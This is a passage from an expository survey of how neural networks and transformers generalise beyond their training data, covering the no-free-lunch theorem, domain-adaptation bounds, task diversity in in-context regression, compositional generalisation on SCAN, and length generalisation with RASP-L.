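The theorem applies when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Wolpert acknowledges that some methods have an advantage under squared error. If the answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, while guessing 0 or 1 gives an average error of 0.5.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reject the assumption that every rule is equally likely. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but nearly all sequences of that length have no pattern to exploit, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by even ten bits. Averaging over all possible rules therefore means averaging almost entirely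 over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real data sets are highly compressible, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity.

Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 comes from (2 + i) × i, with i counting up from zero. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. They then had untrained copies of GPT-2 generate sequences of two symbols. Simple sequences again appeared far more often than chance would predict, so some of the bias is present before training. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images, and networks designed for images still learned to classify them well.

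This is a good reply to the claim that machine learning needs a specially designed method for every problem, but it does not rebut the fourth premise of the underdetermination argument. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a method cannot learn well and out-of-distribution examples on which a trained model fails, and their evidence concerns the first. A preference for simple rules can also favour a shortcut, as in the squaring example, where the straight line is simpler than the parabola but wrong.

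*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that what counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the rules. In Python, a program that adds in base 10 is shorter than one that adds in base 9, because Python reads and prints numbers in base 10 by default. In a language built around base 9, the base-9 program would be shorter. The article therefore treats a network's bias towards simplicity as a substantive assumption about which models are good. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that every predictor has some kind of simplicity bias, so identifying the one that neural networks have is only the start of an explanation.

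*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says that the usual defence of an inductive bias is that it has worked before. That is a reason to expect it to work again only if new tasks resemble old ones in the relevant way. Goldblum and colleagues trace the worry that this defence is circular to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Wolpert's earlier article, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, made the same point in terms of physics: anyone who fits a model to data and then uses it on new cases is assuming something about the physical universe. The assumption may well be true, but the training data cannot prove it.

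### A bound for classifiers

Such assumptions can be made explicit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that learns on a source domain S and then works on a target domain T. Their example is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and applied to the mail of a new one. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of limited samples, the bound is:

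$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

A rule's error on the target (the new mail) is at most its error on the source (the old mail), plus half the divergence between the two domains, plus λ, the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that any rule the method could learn can achieve. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new mail. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of rules, so it is between 0 and 2. Developers can estimate it without knowing which messages are spam.

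Suppose the filter misclassifies 2 percent of the old mail, the divergence is 0.6 and λ is 1 percent. The error on the new mail is then at most 2 + 30 + 1 = 33 percent.

The proof compares the trained filter with the best joint rule. Suppose the joint rule is wrong on 0.5 percent of the messages in each domain. On the old mail, the two disagree on at most 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 percent of messages. The divergence limits the increase in disagreement to 30 percentage points, so they disagree on at most 32.5 percent of the new mail. Since the joint rule is wrong on 0.5 percent of the new mail, the trained filter is wrong on at most 32.5 + 0.5 = 33 percent.

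Unlike the ceiling based on the ratio of test frequency to training frequency, this bound can be useful even if the new mail contains things absent from the old. But it is useful only if the set of rules the method can learn is limited. If the method could learn two rules that agree on all the old mail and disagree on all the new, the divergence is 2 and the bound exceeds 100 percent. A large neural network is flexible enough to represent such pairs when the domains don't overlap. This is the underdetermination argument expressed in numbers. Calculating λ also requires correct answers from the new domain. If the new user considers newsletters spam and the existing users don't, no single rule will suit both, however similar their mail looks.

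For generative models, the bound is only an analogy. It assumes that each input has one of two labels, and the proof relies on two classifiers that are both nearly always right also nearly always agreeing, whereas two good translations of a sentence may have hardly a word in common. The next-token loss also measures probabilities instead of counting disagreements, and Ben-David and colleagues note that other losses lead to bounds of a different form. So one can't put a language model's loss into the formula to calculate how often the model will fail on a new task. Success still depends on how different the new inputs are, and on whether one rule can serve both the old task and the new one.

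### The absence of a guarantee

A model can still be right outside its training data. Reizinger and colleagues' Transformer often kept the numbers of a's and b's equal on prompts where its loss did not reward this, and a ReLU network that has learned a linear function from suitable data is right at any distance from that data. The training data alone cannot guarantee such success, but a guarantee is possible with an added assumption, such as Xu and colleagues' assumption that the target is linear. Wider training data, including a greater variety of tasks, can rule out some of the competing rules, but any finite set of examples leaves others.

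The argument applies equally to people and animals, since their experience is finite too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. They turned out to be smelling the paint on the walls. Whether models generalise worse than people therefore depends on how well the biases of each suit the task, which has to be tested and can't be inferred from underdetermination.

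## How the variety of training tasks decides what is learned

Researchers use small experiments, in which they choose every training task, to find out how varied the tasks must be before a model learns a general rule.

In the most common experiment, each input x is a list of d numbers, and the output y is a weighted sum of them, often with a little random noise:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + \text{noise}$$

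The coefficients w define the task. If d is 2 and the coefficients are 2 and −1, the input (1, 1) gives 1 and the input (3, 1) gives 5. Each prompt contains several such input-output pairs followed by a new input x, and a transformer has to predict the output y. The coefficients differ between prompts and never appear in them, so the model must infer them from the pairs by in-context learning. Without noise, d pairs are normally enough to determine all d coefficients.

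A transformer could succeed on its training tasks in two ways. It could learn a general method for estimating any coefficients from the examples in the prompt, like the regression formulas in statistics textbooks, or it could store the coefficients that occurred in training and pick the ones that fit those examples. Only the general method works on tasks unlike those in training.

### The ideal learner for a few tasks

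Suppose the training data contain M tasks, all equally common. The predictions with the lowest possible training loss come from a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior (the probability of each task before any examples) and updates it using the prompt. Its estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

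Here σ² is the noise variance, and tasks that fit the examples better get more weight. With d = 1, a task is the slope of a line. Suppose the training tasks are the slopes 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a new slope, 2.2. For simplicity, let every example be x = 1, y = 2.2. The table compares the Bayesian learner with ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while shrinking its estimate slightly towards zero. Ridge regression is the ideal learner if the slopes come from a normal distribution over all values.

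| Examples in the prompt | Ideal learner for slopes 1 and 3 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

The narrow learner becomes certain that the slope is 3, because 3 is closer to 2.2 than 1 is. Its prior gives the slope 2.2 a probability of zero, so no amount of evidence can raise this probability. A transformer that minimised its training loss perfectly would make the same mistake.

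### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether transformers behave like this. Each regression task had eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. They trained each model on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a normal distribution, varying the size of the set up to about a million, and tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

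With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the narrow ideal learner, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to differ from that learner and did much better than it on new tasks, eventually performing about as well as ridge regression.

To locate the switch, the researchers kept the set of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts from it. The extra data made the model more specialised and worse at new tasks when the number of tasks was below a threshold, and more like ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 128 (the number of values it uses to represent each item in the prompt). It was between 2,048 and 4,096 for one with 4 layers and a width of 64.

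Above the threshold, the transformer learned a general rule even though this gave it a slightly higher training loss than the narrow ideal learner. The underdetermination argument does not cover this case, because it was about rules that fit the training data equally well. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process implicitly favours simpler solutions. An explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, although it also made predictions less accurate. The transformer still did better on new tasks when each task in the ideal learner's prior was blurred by the best possible amount. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the network stores thousands of tasks imprecisely and so its memory covers the gaps between them.

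The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 coefficients to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. This growth is surprisingly slow, because the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially.

### Whether the general solution lasts

More training data can also destroy a general solution, according to Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. In their experiment, a task is a topic, which is a fixed list of probabilities for the K tokens of a vocabulary, and every document consists of random tokens from one of D topics. The general solution counts tokens in the document so far:

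$$P(\text{next token is } a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ has occurred} + 1}{t + K}$$

where t is the number of tokens so far. With a vocabulary of 32, a token that made up three of the first eight gets a probability of 4/40, or 10 percent. The specialised solution works out which of the D trained topics the document belongs to and uses that topic's probabilities.

The amount of data needed to learn the general solution does not depend on the number of topics. The specialised solution requires more than roughly D × K training tokens, where D × K is the number of probabilities the model has to learn. For 512 topics and 32 tokens, this is 16,384 training tokens, or 128 documents of 128 tokens each. With enough topics, the model therefore learns the general solution first. One-layer transformers followed the theory closely. Their loss on new topics fell, then rose when the training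 data reached this size, while their loss on the trained topics kept falling.

Adding topics lengthens the general phase, but Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this phase always ends as the data grow, unless something such as a limit on the model's parameters or training time prevents it. The high-diversity models of Raventós and colleagues did not return to specialising, even after two million training steps for the smaller transformer. Raventós and colleagues suspect an implicit preference for simplicity, which would reconcile the two results, but neither study shows that this is the reason.

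Models can also switch repeatedly between ways of predicting during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on between 8 and 1,024 Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each point in training, each model's behaviour was close to that of one of four ideal predictors, two of which memorise the training chains and two of which generalise.

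### Leaving out a region of tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks in their experiment from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they tested local generalisation over tasks instead of inputs. Goddard, Smith and colleagues instead left a whole region of tasks out of training (*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, 2025).

Their tasks have ten coefficients whose squares add up to 1, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. One point serves as the pole, and the training tasks come from the cap of all points within an angle φ of it. On a globe, a 60° cap would cover everything north of latitude 30° N, and a 120° cap everything north of 30° S. The researchers trained transformers on caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 50 examples per prompt, and tested them on tasks from narrow bands all the way to the opposite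 pole.

Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well only on tasks inside their cap, although those trained on caps of 45° or more had some success outside it. Models trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had no training tasks. When the examples contained noise, this change occurred at about 135° instead.

The ideal learner for a cap could not have done this. With many examples and little noise, its estimate settles on the trained task nearest to the true one. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, as they were here, the expected squared error of using coefficients ŵ when the true ones are w is the squared distance between them. For two directions separated by an angle θ:

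$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The nearest trained task to the opposite pole is on the edge of the cap, 180° − φ away. For a 60° cap, the error is 2 − 2cos 120° = 3. A model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero has an error of only 1, so it would do better here than the ideal learner for the narrow cap. The table gives the ideal learner's error for several caps, with the share of all directions each cap contains.

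| Cap (φ) | Error at the opposite pole | Share of directions, d = 10 | Share of directions, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3.00 | 6% | 25% |
| 90° | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 1.00 | 94% | 75% |
| 135° | 0.59 | 99% | 85% |
| 180° | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns qualify the result. When d is 10, a 120° cap covers about 94 percent of all directions, so a model trained on it generalises to the remaining 6 percent. Success there is still remarkable because those directions are the least like the rest, but the model hasn't learned from a small part of the space. Models trained on half of the directions or fewer remained specialised. However, the share of directions doesn't determine when models switch to generalising, because the switch stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues reduced d to 3, where such a cap leaves out a quarter of the directions. It also stayed there when they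 changed the number of layers.

They then varied the number of training tasks together with the size of the cap. They used 12 caps and ten numbers of tasks from 4 to 2,048, and trained every combination four times, which makes 480 models. The results fell into three phases:

- With too few tasks, models did well on the training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With many tasks from a small cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap but failed outside it.
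- With many tasks from a large cap, they handled new tasks everywhere.

The boundary of the third phase ran diagonally, so the number of tasks needed depended on how widely they were spread. A large number of similar tasks therefore can't fully replace variety.

Similar switches occurred for other kinds of task. When the answer was yes or no instead of a number, the switch came at about 135°. When each task was a small neural network, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the network's parameters. The 120° angle is therefore specific to the original set-up.

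### What a model gains by specialising

A specialised model needs fewer examples. If all tasks lie within 15° of the pole, a model that uses the pole's coefficients has an error of at most 2 − 2cos 15°, or about 0.07, before any examples. A learner with no prior information about the tasks starts with an error of 1 and needs ten examples to determine ten coefficients.

Goddard and colleagues compared their models with ordinary least squares, which finds the coefficients that best fit the prompt, with no assumption about which are likely. On short prompts from inside their cap, models trained on caps of up to about 90° were more accurate than least squares, while models trained on caps above 120° performed similarly to least squares. On long prompts, where the examples alone determine the answer, the 15° model was less accurate than least squares even inside its cap.

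*Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds the same trade-off when the training tasks vary in only a few directions. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the trade-off in terms of the prior's tails, meaning the probability the prior gives to tasks far from the typical ones. Heavier tails improve accuracy on distant tasks and reduce it on typical ones. This is partly because heavier tails make distant tasks more common in training, which lowers the ratio of their test frequency to their training frequency.

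Specialising is a sensible use of narrow training data if the model will only face similar tasks, and it becomes a disadvantage only when the tasks change.

### Which tasks, as well as how many

The training tasks also have to vary in the ways that matter for the new task. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for linear attention, a simplified form of the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of the prompt. Their model generalises to every task in the span of its training tasks, meaning every task that can be built by scaling the training tasks and adding them together. This includes regions where the training distribution has zero probability, so a support shift alone does not prevent generalisation. The model fails on tasks outside the span. For example, if the coefficient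 on the third input was zero in every training task, the model has not learned to use that input.

Full transformers can fail on new tasks even when those tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. The models that Goddard and colleagues trained on small caps failed outside them, although even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions. The simplified model may generalise more easily because it is less able to specialise. Cagnetta and Christensen note that an earlier linear model of this kind could not represent the specialised solution exactly.

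Within the span of the training tasks, how well a model performs a task depends on how much the training tasks varied in that task's direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer when the training and test tasks vary differently. One part of the error measures misalignment, which they explain with a simpler measure that divides the variance of the test tasks in each direction by the variance of the training tasks in that direction, then averages the results. Suppose each task has two coefficients, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4 in training. The measure is 1 if the test tasks vary in the same way, 0.625 if all the variance (2.0 in total) is in the first coefficient, and 2.5 if it is all in the second. The full formula also accounts for noise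 and the limited numbers of tasks and examples.

The formula implies that adding training tasks that are poorly aligned with the test can increase the error. When training tasks are scarce, it can be better to train on a narrower range of tasks than the test contains, because the model then learns the most important directions well. In a two-layer transformer with standard attention, the formula's ranking of test distributions by difficulty correlated at 0.99 with the actual ranking. The simpler measure reached 0.96, so most of the formula's success comes from comparing variances.

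Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, found that the choice of training tasks matters in arithmetic too. They trained small transformers on sets of integer tasks, such as addition and reversing digits, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new task, which was to find the number before a given number.

| Training tasks | Accuracy on the new task |
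|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Four tasks | 0.3% |
| Eight tasks, including finding the next number | 72.2% |
| The same set without finding the next number | 16.6% |
| Sixteen tasks | 21.0% |

The models trained on eight tasks succeeded mostly because of one closely related task. Those trained on sixteen did worse, partly because the researchers kept total training fixed, so each task got a smaller share. Doubling the training raised their accuracy only to 36.1 percent. None of this helped with sorting a list, where the models trained on eight tasks still scored zero. The figures are averages of only three runs, which varied widely, but the gap between 72 and 17 percent is large enough to take seriously.

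### A rule that survives reversed roles

The regression experiments test whether a model learns a method for estimating numbers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tests whether variety also leads to abstract rules about symbols. Each prompt contains an example that follows one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and then the first two items of a new sequence, for which the model has to supply the third. The experiment used arbitrary tokens, but the task is the same with words. After "red blue blue, cup tree", the answer is "tree", because the example repeats its second word. After "red blue red, cup tree", it is "cup".

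A model could learn a shortcut if each word always plays the same role in training. Suppose "red" and "cup" occur only as A, and "blue" and "tree" only as B. The model could then learn to repeat the last word whenever the third word is "blue", without comparing the words in the example. In a test with reversed roles, such as "blue red blue, tree cup", this shortcut gives "cup", but the right answer is "tree".

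The researchers trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, with about 90 million weights, from scratch. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each with a fixed role, did well on ordinary test prompts but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test, even though their tokens also had fixed roles during training. Relying on those fixed roles would have worked perfectly on their training data too, but the models would have had to learn each token's role separately. This may be why they learned the abstract rule instead.

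Li and Webb tested whether the models had learned symbolic mechanisms, meaning internal representations of a token's role that do not depend on which token it is. They measured the average internal activity for each role at the third token, then replaced one role's activity with the other's in new prompts. If a model uses such a representation, its answer should switch to the one required by the other pattern. In models trained with no fixed roles, the answer switched in 5 percent of cases with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and in nearly all cases with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the figure from 5 to 95 percent, so more varied tasks had much the same effect as more varied inputs.

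These figures are from when each model first reached 95 percent accuracy. With much longer training, models with small vocabularies also developed symbolic mechanisms. Longer training therefore led to a more abstract rule here, whereas more data led to a more specialised one in the topic experiment. A likely reason is that the topic model could lower its training loss by specialising, while the pattern model's abstract rule already fitted its training data perfectly.

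The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer in turn, ending with attention, which left a plain network that receives all the tokens at once. This network still developed symbolic mechanisms and depended on vocabulary size in the same way, but took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy. Inductive bias still matters, since all these networks needed a bias towards the abstract rule over a shortcut that fitted the data equally well, but that bias is not peculiar to transformers.

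### From small models to large ones

These thresholds don't translate directly into requirements for large language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks, let alone count them. A regression task is a list of coefficients, but a web page with a recipe, unit conversions and replies to readers' comments could count as one task or as dozens. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) also describes the evidence on task diversity as applying to narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

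Model size also matters. The larger regression transformer needed about eight times as many tasks as the smaller one before it generalised. Li and Webb found something similar with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. A tiny transformer with half a million weights had symbolic mechanisms as soon as it mastered the task, while the standard one went through a long phase without them. A bigger network has more room for a specialised solution, so it may need more variety before it learns a general one. This effect may level off, since widening the larger regression transformer did not raise its threshold further. Large language models also train on vastly more varied data, so it is hard to say whether that variety outweighs the effect of their size.

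Some direct evidence comes from large models. Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that pretrained language models contain attention components that represent a token's role regardless of its identity. Li and Webb found the same kind of component in their small transformers, but not the other components that large models use to apply a rule to a new case. However, Kwon and colleagues cite 2025 work which found that in-context learning on language data generally works only within the training distribution, although many regression studies had reported that it works well under distribution shift.

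The small models also have to answer immediately, so a regression transformer that has specialised in a 60° cap cannot first turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, as a reasoning model did with the base-7 sum.

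## New combinations and longer problems

Suppose a café sells sandwiches with five choices to make (bread, filling, cheese, sauce and side) and ten options for each. There are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible orders. If every option adds a fixed amount to the bill, a customer can work out all the prices from 46 orders: one basic order and the 45 orders that differ from it in one choice (nine for each of the five choices). If the price can also depend on every pair of options, the customer needs 856 orders. If the café sets each price separately, the customer needs all 100,000, because no price can be worked out from the others.

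Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Language models need it constantly, because most sentences longer than a few words combine familiar words in a new way. It depends on a suitable inductive bias, since the 46 orders alone do not prove that prices add up.

The choice of examples matters too. If rye bread and salmon only occur together, we can work out their combined price but not the price of each, so the price of rye bread with ham remains unknown. Researchers have stated several formal conditions to exclude such gaps, including connected support, which Redhardt and colleagues used in 2025. According to *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), these conditions generally require that every part occur in every position where it might be needed and that the combinations be diverse enough.

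### The argument about systematic thought

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made composition central to the dispute over connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units are good models of thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that thoughts have parts, and that the mind processes them according to how those parts are arranged. They argued that a network that learns associations could in principle master one sentence without the other. Even if a particular network mastered both, connectionism would not explain why people always do. And if the network contained structured representations, it would just be one way of building a machine that manipulates symbols.

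*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes two main replies. One is that human thought is less systematic and rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, and the other is that more sophisticated networks can be more systematic than basic ones. The philosopher Tim van Gelder also questioned whether a structured representation has to contain its parts side by side, as a written sentence contains its words. In what he called functional compositionality, a representation can be built from parts without containing them in this way. *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) adopts his notion as a better fit for neural networks.

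### SCAN

These arguments relied largely on thought experiments. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct sequence for "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the standard choice for language before transformers. The table gives the best network's accuracy on commands left out of training.

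| Commands left out of training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test measured only in-distribution performance. The networks needed surprisingly few examples to do well on it, reaching about 93 percent accuracy after training on 4 percent of the commands.

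In the "jump" test, the networks were trained many times on "jump" by itself and on the other verbs in every kind of combination. They still could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained on that action in many positions, while jumping occurred only by itself. In one network, the representations of "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15.

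Nothing in the training data showed that "jump" combines like other verbs, which may have made the test unfair. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combinations with "jump". With eight of them, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3 percent, and with 32 it rose to 88.4 percent. A learner that had grasped the rule for "twice" should not have needed so many. The successful networks also made strange mistakes. One handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

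*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two follow-up studies. One used new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. The other found that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors were not systematic.

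### Training a network to compose

The 2023 study by Lake and Baroni used an ordinary transformer but changed how it was trained. Each training episode had its own invented grammar. The transformer received example instructions with their outputs, then a new instruction that combined the same words differently. Word meanings changed from one episode to the next, so the transformer had to infer them from the examples, as it did with the coefficients in the regression experiments.

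Lake and Baroni then gave the same test to 25 people. Each person studied 14 instructions in made-up words, shown with the rows of coloured circles they stood for, and then had to produce the circles for ten new instructions. People were right in 80.7 percent of cases, and the network in 82.4 percent. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent.

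The close match is partly a result of the design. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour, including mistakes, so they put typical human errors into the training data at about the rate people had made them. The network's accuracy when it always gives its most probable answer is a better measure of its ability. By that measure, the most systematic training run got every instruction right.

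People also brought inductive biases of their own. Another 29 participants had to guess the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen of them used one circle for each word, in the order of the words, with a different colour for each different word. Such guesses help when a language works like that, but they also explain some errors in the main test, where people translated a word as a colour when it was an instruction to rearrange or repeat other words.

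A similar training method, which kept swapping the meanings of words, brought the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test below 1 percent. So a standard network without built-in symbolic machinery can compose systematically if it is trained to do so. This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about what networks can do, but it leaves open how people become systematic, since children don't learn language from thousands of invented grammars.

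The usual objection is that such a network still fails on kinds of composition it has not practised. The benchmark results do not answer this, because the tests covered new words and new combinations of words, not new sentence structures. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis suspect that the network simply learned the distribution from which the grammars came, which they say does not require compositionality. On their account, the network generalises locally over tasks, not to a new region of tasks. The best run also inferred a few rules that had not been part of its training, which is some evidence against the objection but does not show that the network can handle arbitrary new grammar.

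### A high score without reusable parts

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also question whether a good score on new combinations proves that a model has learned reusable parts. They gave networks images of one coloured object on a black background, and the networks had to produce the image that would follow a given action. Shape, colour and action each had two possible values, giving eight combinations. The training data contained four of these, a starting combination and three others that each changed one attribute. These four would be enough to work out the rest if the effects of the attributes were independent.

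In one version of the task, the action was to move the object left or up. An ordinary transformer got about 40 percent of images right when the combination differed from the nearest training combination in one attribute, and none when it differed in two. A network designed to recognise separate objects did even worse. But a network that could only copy whole rows and columns of pixels scored 100 percent in both cases.

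The researchers could see where this network had copied each pixel from. It moved the object correctly but moved the background with it, so it had not learned to treat the object as separate. Its perfect score came from a bias towards copying rows and columns, which its designers had chosen to suit this version of the task. In the other version, where the object had to rotate by 90 or 180 degrees, that approach was wrong, and the network no longer generalised to any meaningful degree.

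The experiment shows convincingly that a score on new combinations can be misleading. It is weaker evidence that ordinary networks cannot learn to compose, because it used only four combinations and networks with only four to six million weights. In SCAN, adding a few dozen combinations made a large difference.

### Multiplication and stored fragments

Long multiplication combines a few simple operations many times, which makes it a natural test for language models. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 percent of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the intermediate steps did not prevent the drop.

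To find out why, Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into steps. To multiply 49 by 7, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then calculates 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Fragments of calculation from problems the model solved occurred significantly more often in the training data than fragments from problems it got wrong. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working.

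Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched stored fragments instead of applying a general procedure. Some parts of an answer allow an even simpler shortcut. For example, a model can get the last digit of a product right using only the last digits of the two numbers. But the evidence on fragments is only a correlation. A model might have learned a real procedure and still carry it out more reliably on steps it has practised often. Access to the models' internal activity could have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not have it.

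### How errors compound

If a model gets each step of a calculation right with a probability of 0.98, the probability that it makes no error in n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36 percent for 50 steps and 13 percent for 100. Dziri and colleagues used this kind of argument to explain why accuracy falls quickly as problems get larger.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent of one another, that a single error ruins the answer and that the model never repairs one. The last assumption makes the most difference. Let ε be the probability of an error at a correct stage, and c the probability of getting back on track at an incorrect one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps is then:

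$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

As n grows, the probability that the model is right approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. If ε is 0.02 and the model has a one-in-ten chance of correcting a mistake at each step (c = 0.10), it is right about 83 percent of the time after 100 steps, compared with 13 percent if it never recovers.

Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was much smaller than ε because they attributed it to luck, such as when a wrong intermediate number happens to lead to the right result. That was reasonable for models that wrote their working once and never went back to it. Reasoning models can check a result by a different method, or discard a line of work and start again, so c may be far larger for them. But checking doesn't help if it repeats the original mistake, as when a model that consistently calculates 7 × 8 as 54 redoes the same multiplication.

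### Why longer inputs are harder

Length generalisation means handling problems longer than any seen in training. The parts are all familiar, but there are more of them, so learned rules that depend on position can fail.

In a sum of two ten-digit numbers written one digit per token, each digit of the second number is 11 tokens after the matching digit of the first. With twenty-digit numbers, the distance is 21 tokens, so a model that has learned to look back 11 tokens will add the wrong digits. To add numbers of any length, it would have to work out the right distance from the length of the input, and this kind of arithmetic on positions is hard for transformers to learn in a form that works for every length. Many transformers also have a separate learned vector for each position, so if no training text goes past position 50, the vector for position 60 is never trained.

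Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks would cause trouble. They designed RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do any other arithmetic with positions. The researchers conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if:

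- a single transformer could solve the task at every length;
- the solution is a simple program in RASP-L;
- the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs.

One hypothesis is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. This would be a preference for simplicity, measured by program length in a language that suits the architecture.

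Copying illustrates this. If every token in a text is different, a model can copy it by finding the token it wrote last and writing the one after it. This works at any length, and transformers trained on texts of up to 40 tokens copied texts of 50 perfectly. With only two different tokens, as in "a b a a b", the last token written occurs in several places, so the model has to track its exact position. Models trained on this version failed on longer texts. Counting, sorting and finding the most common token have simple RASP-L programs, and transformers generalised well on all of them. On addition, and on deciding whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones, they did no better than chance once the test sequences were five or more tokens longer than the training examples.

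Zhou and colleagues then made addition easier to express in RASP-L. They labelled digits with the same place value with the same letter, and had the model write the answer from right to left, so that it could carry as people do on paper. With these changes, most models trained on numbers of more than about 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. When the model had to write the answer from left to right, the labels alone were not enough for such sums, but more varied training examples with long carries solved the problem. These results support the conjecture well because the researchers used it to choose the changes. However, by adding the labels, the researchers solved the problem of position for the model.

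### A formal account

The conjecture has a gap, because failing to find a simple RASP-L program for a task does not show that none exists. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the conjecture with definitions precise enough to use in proofs.

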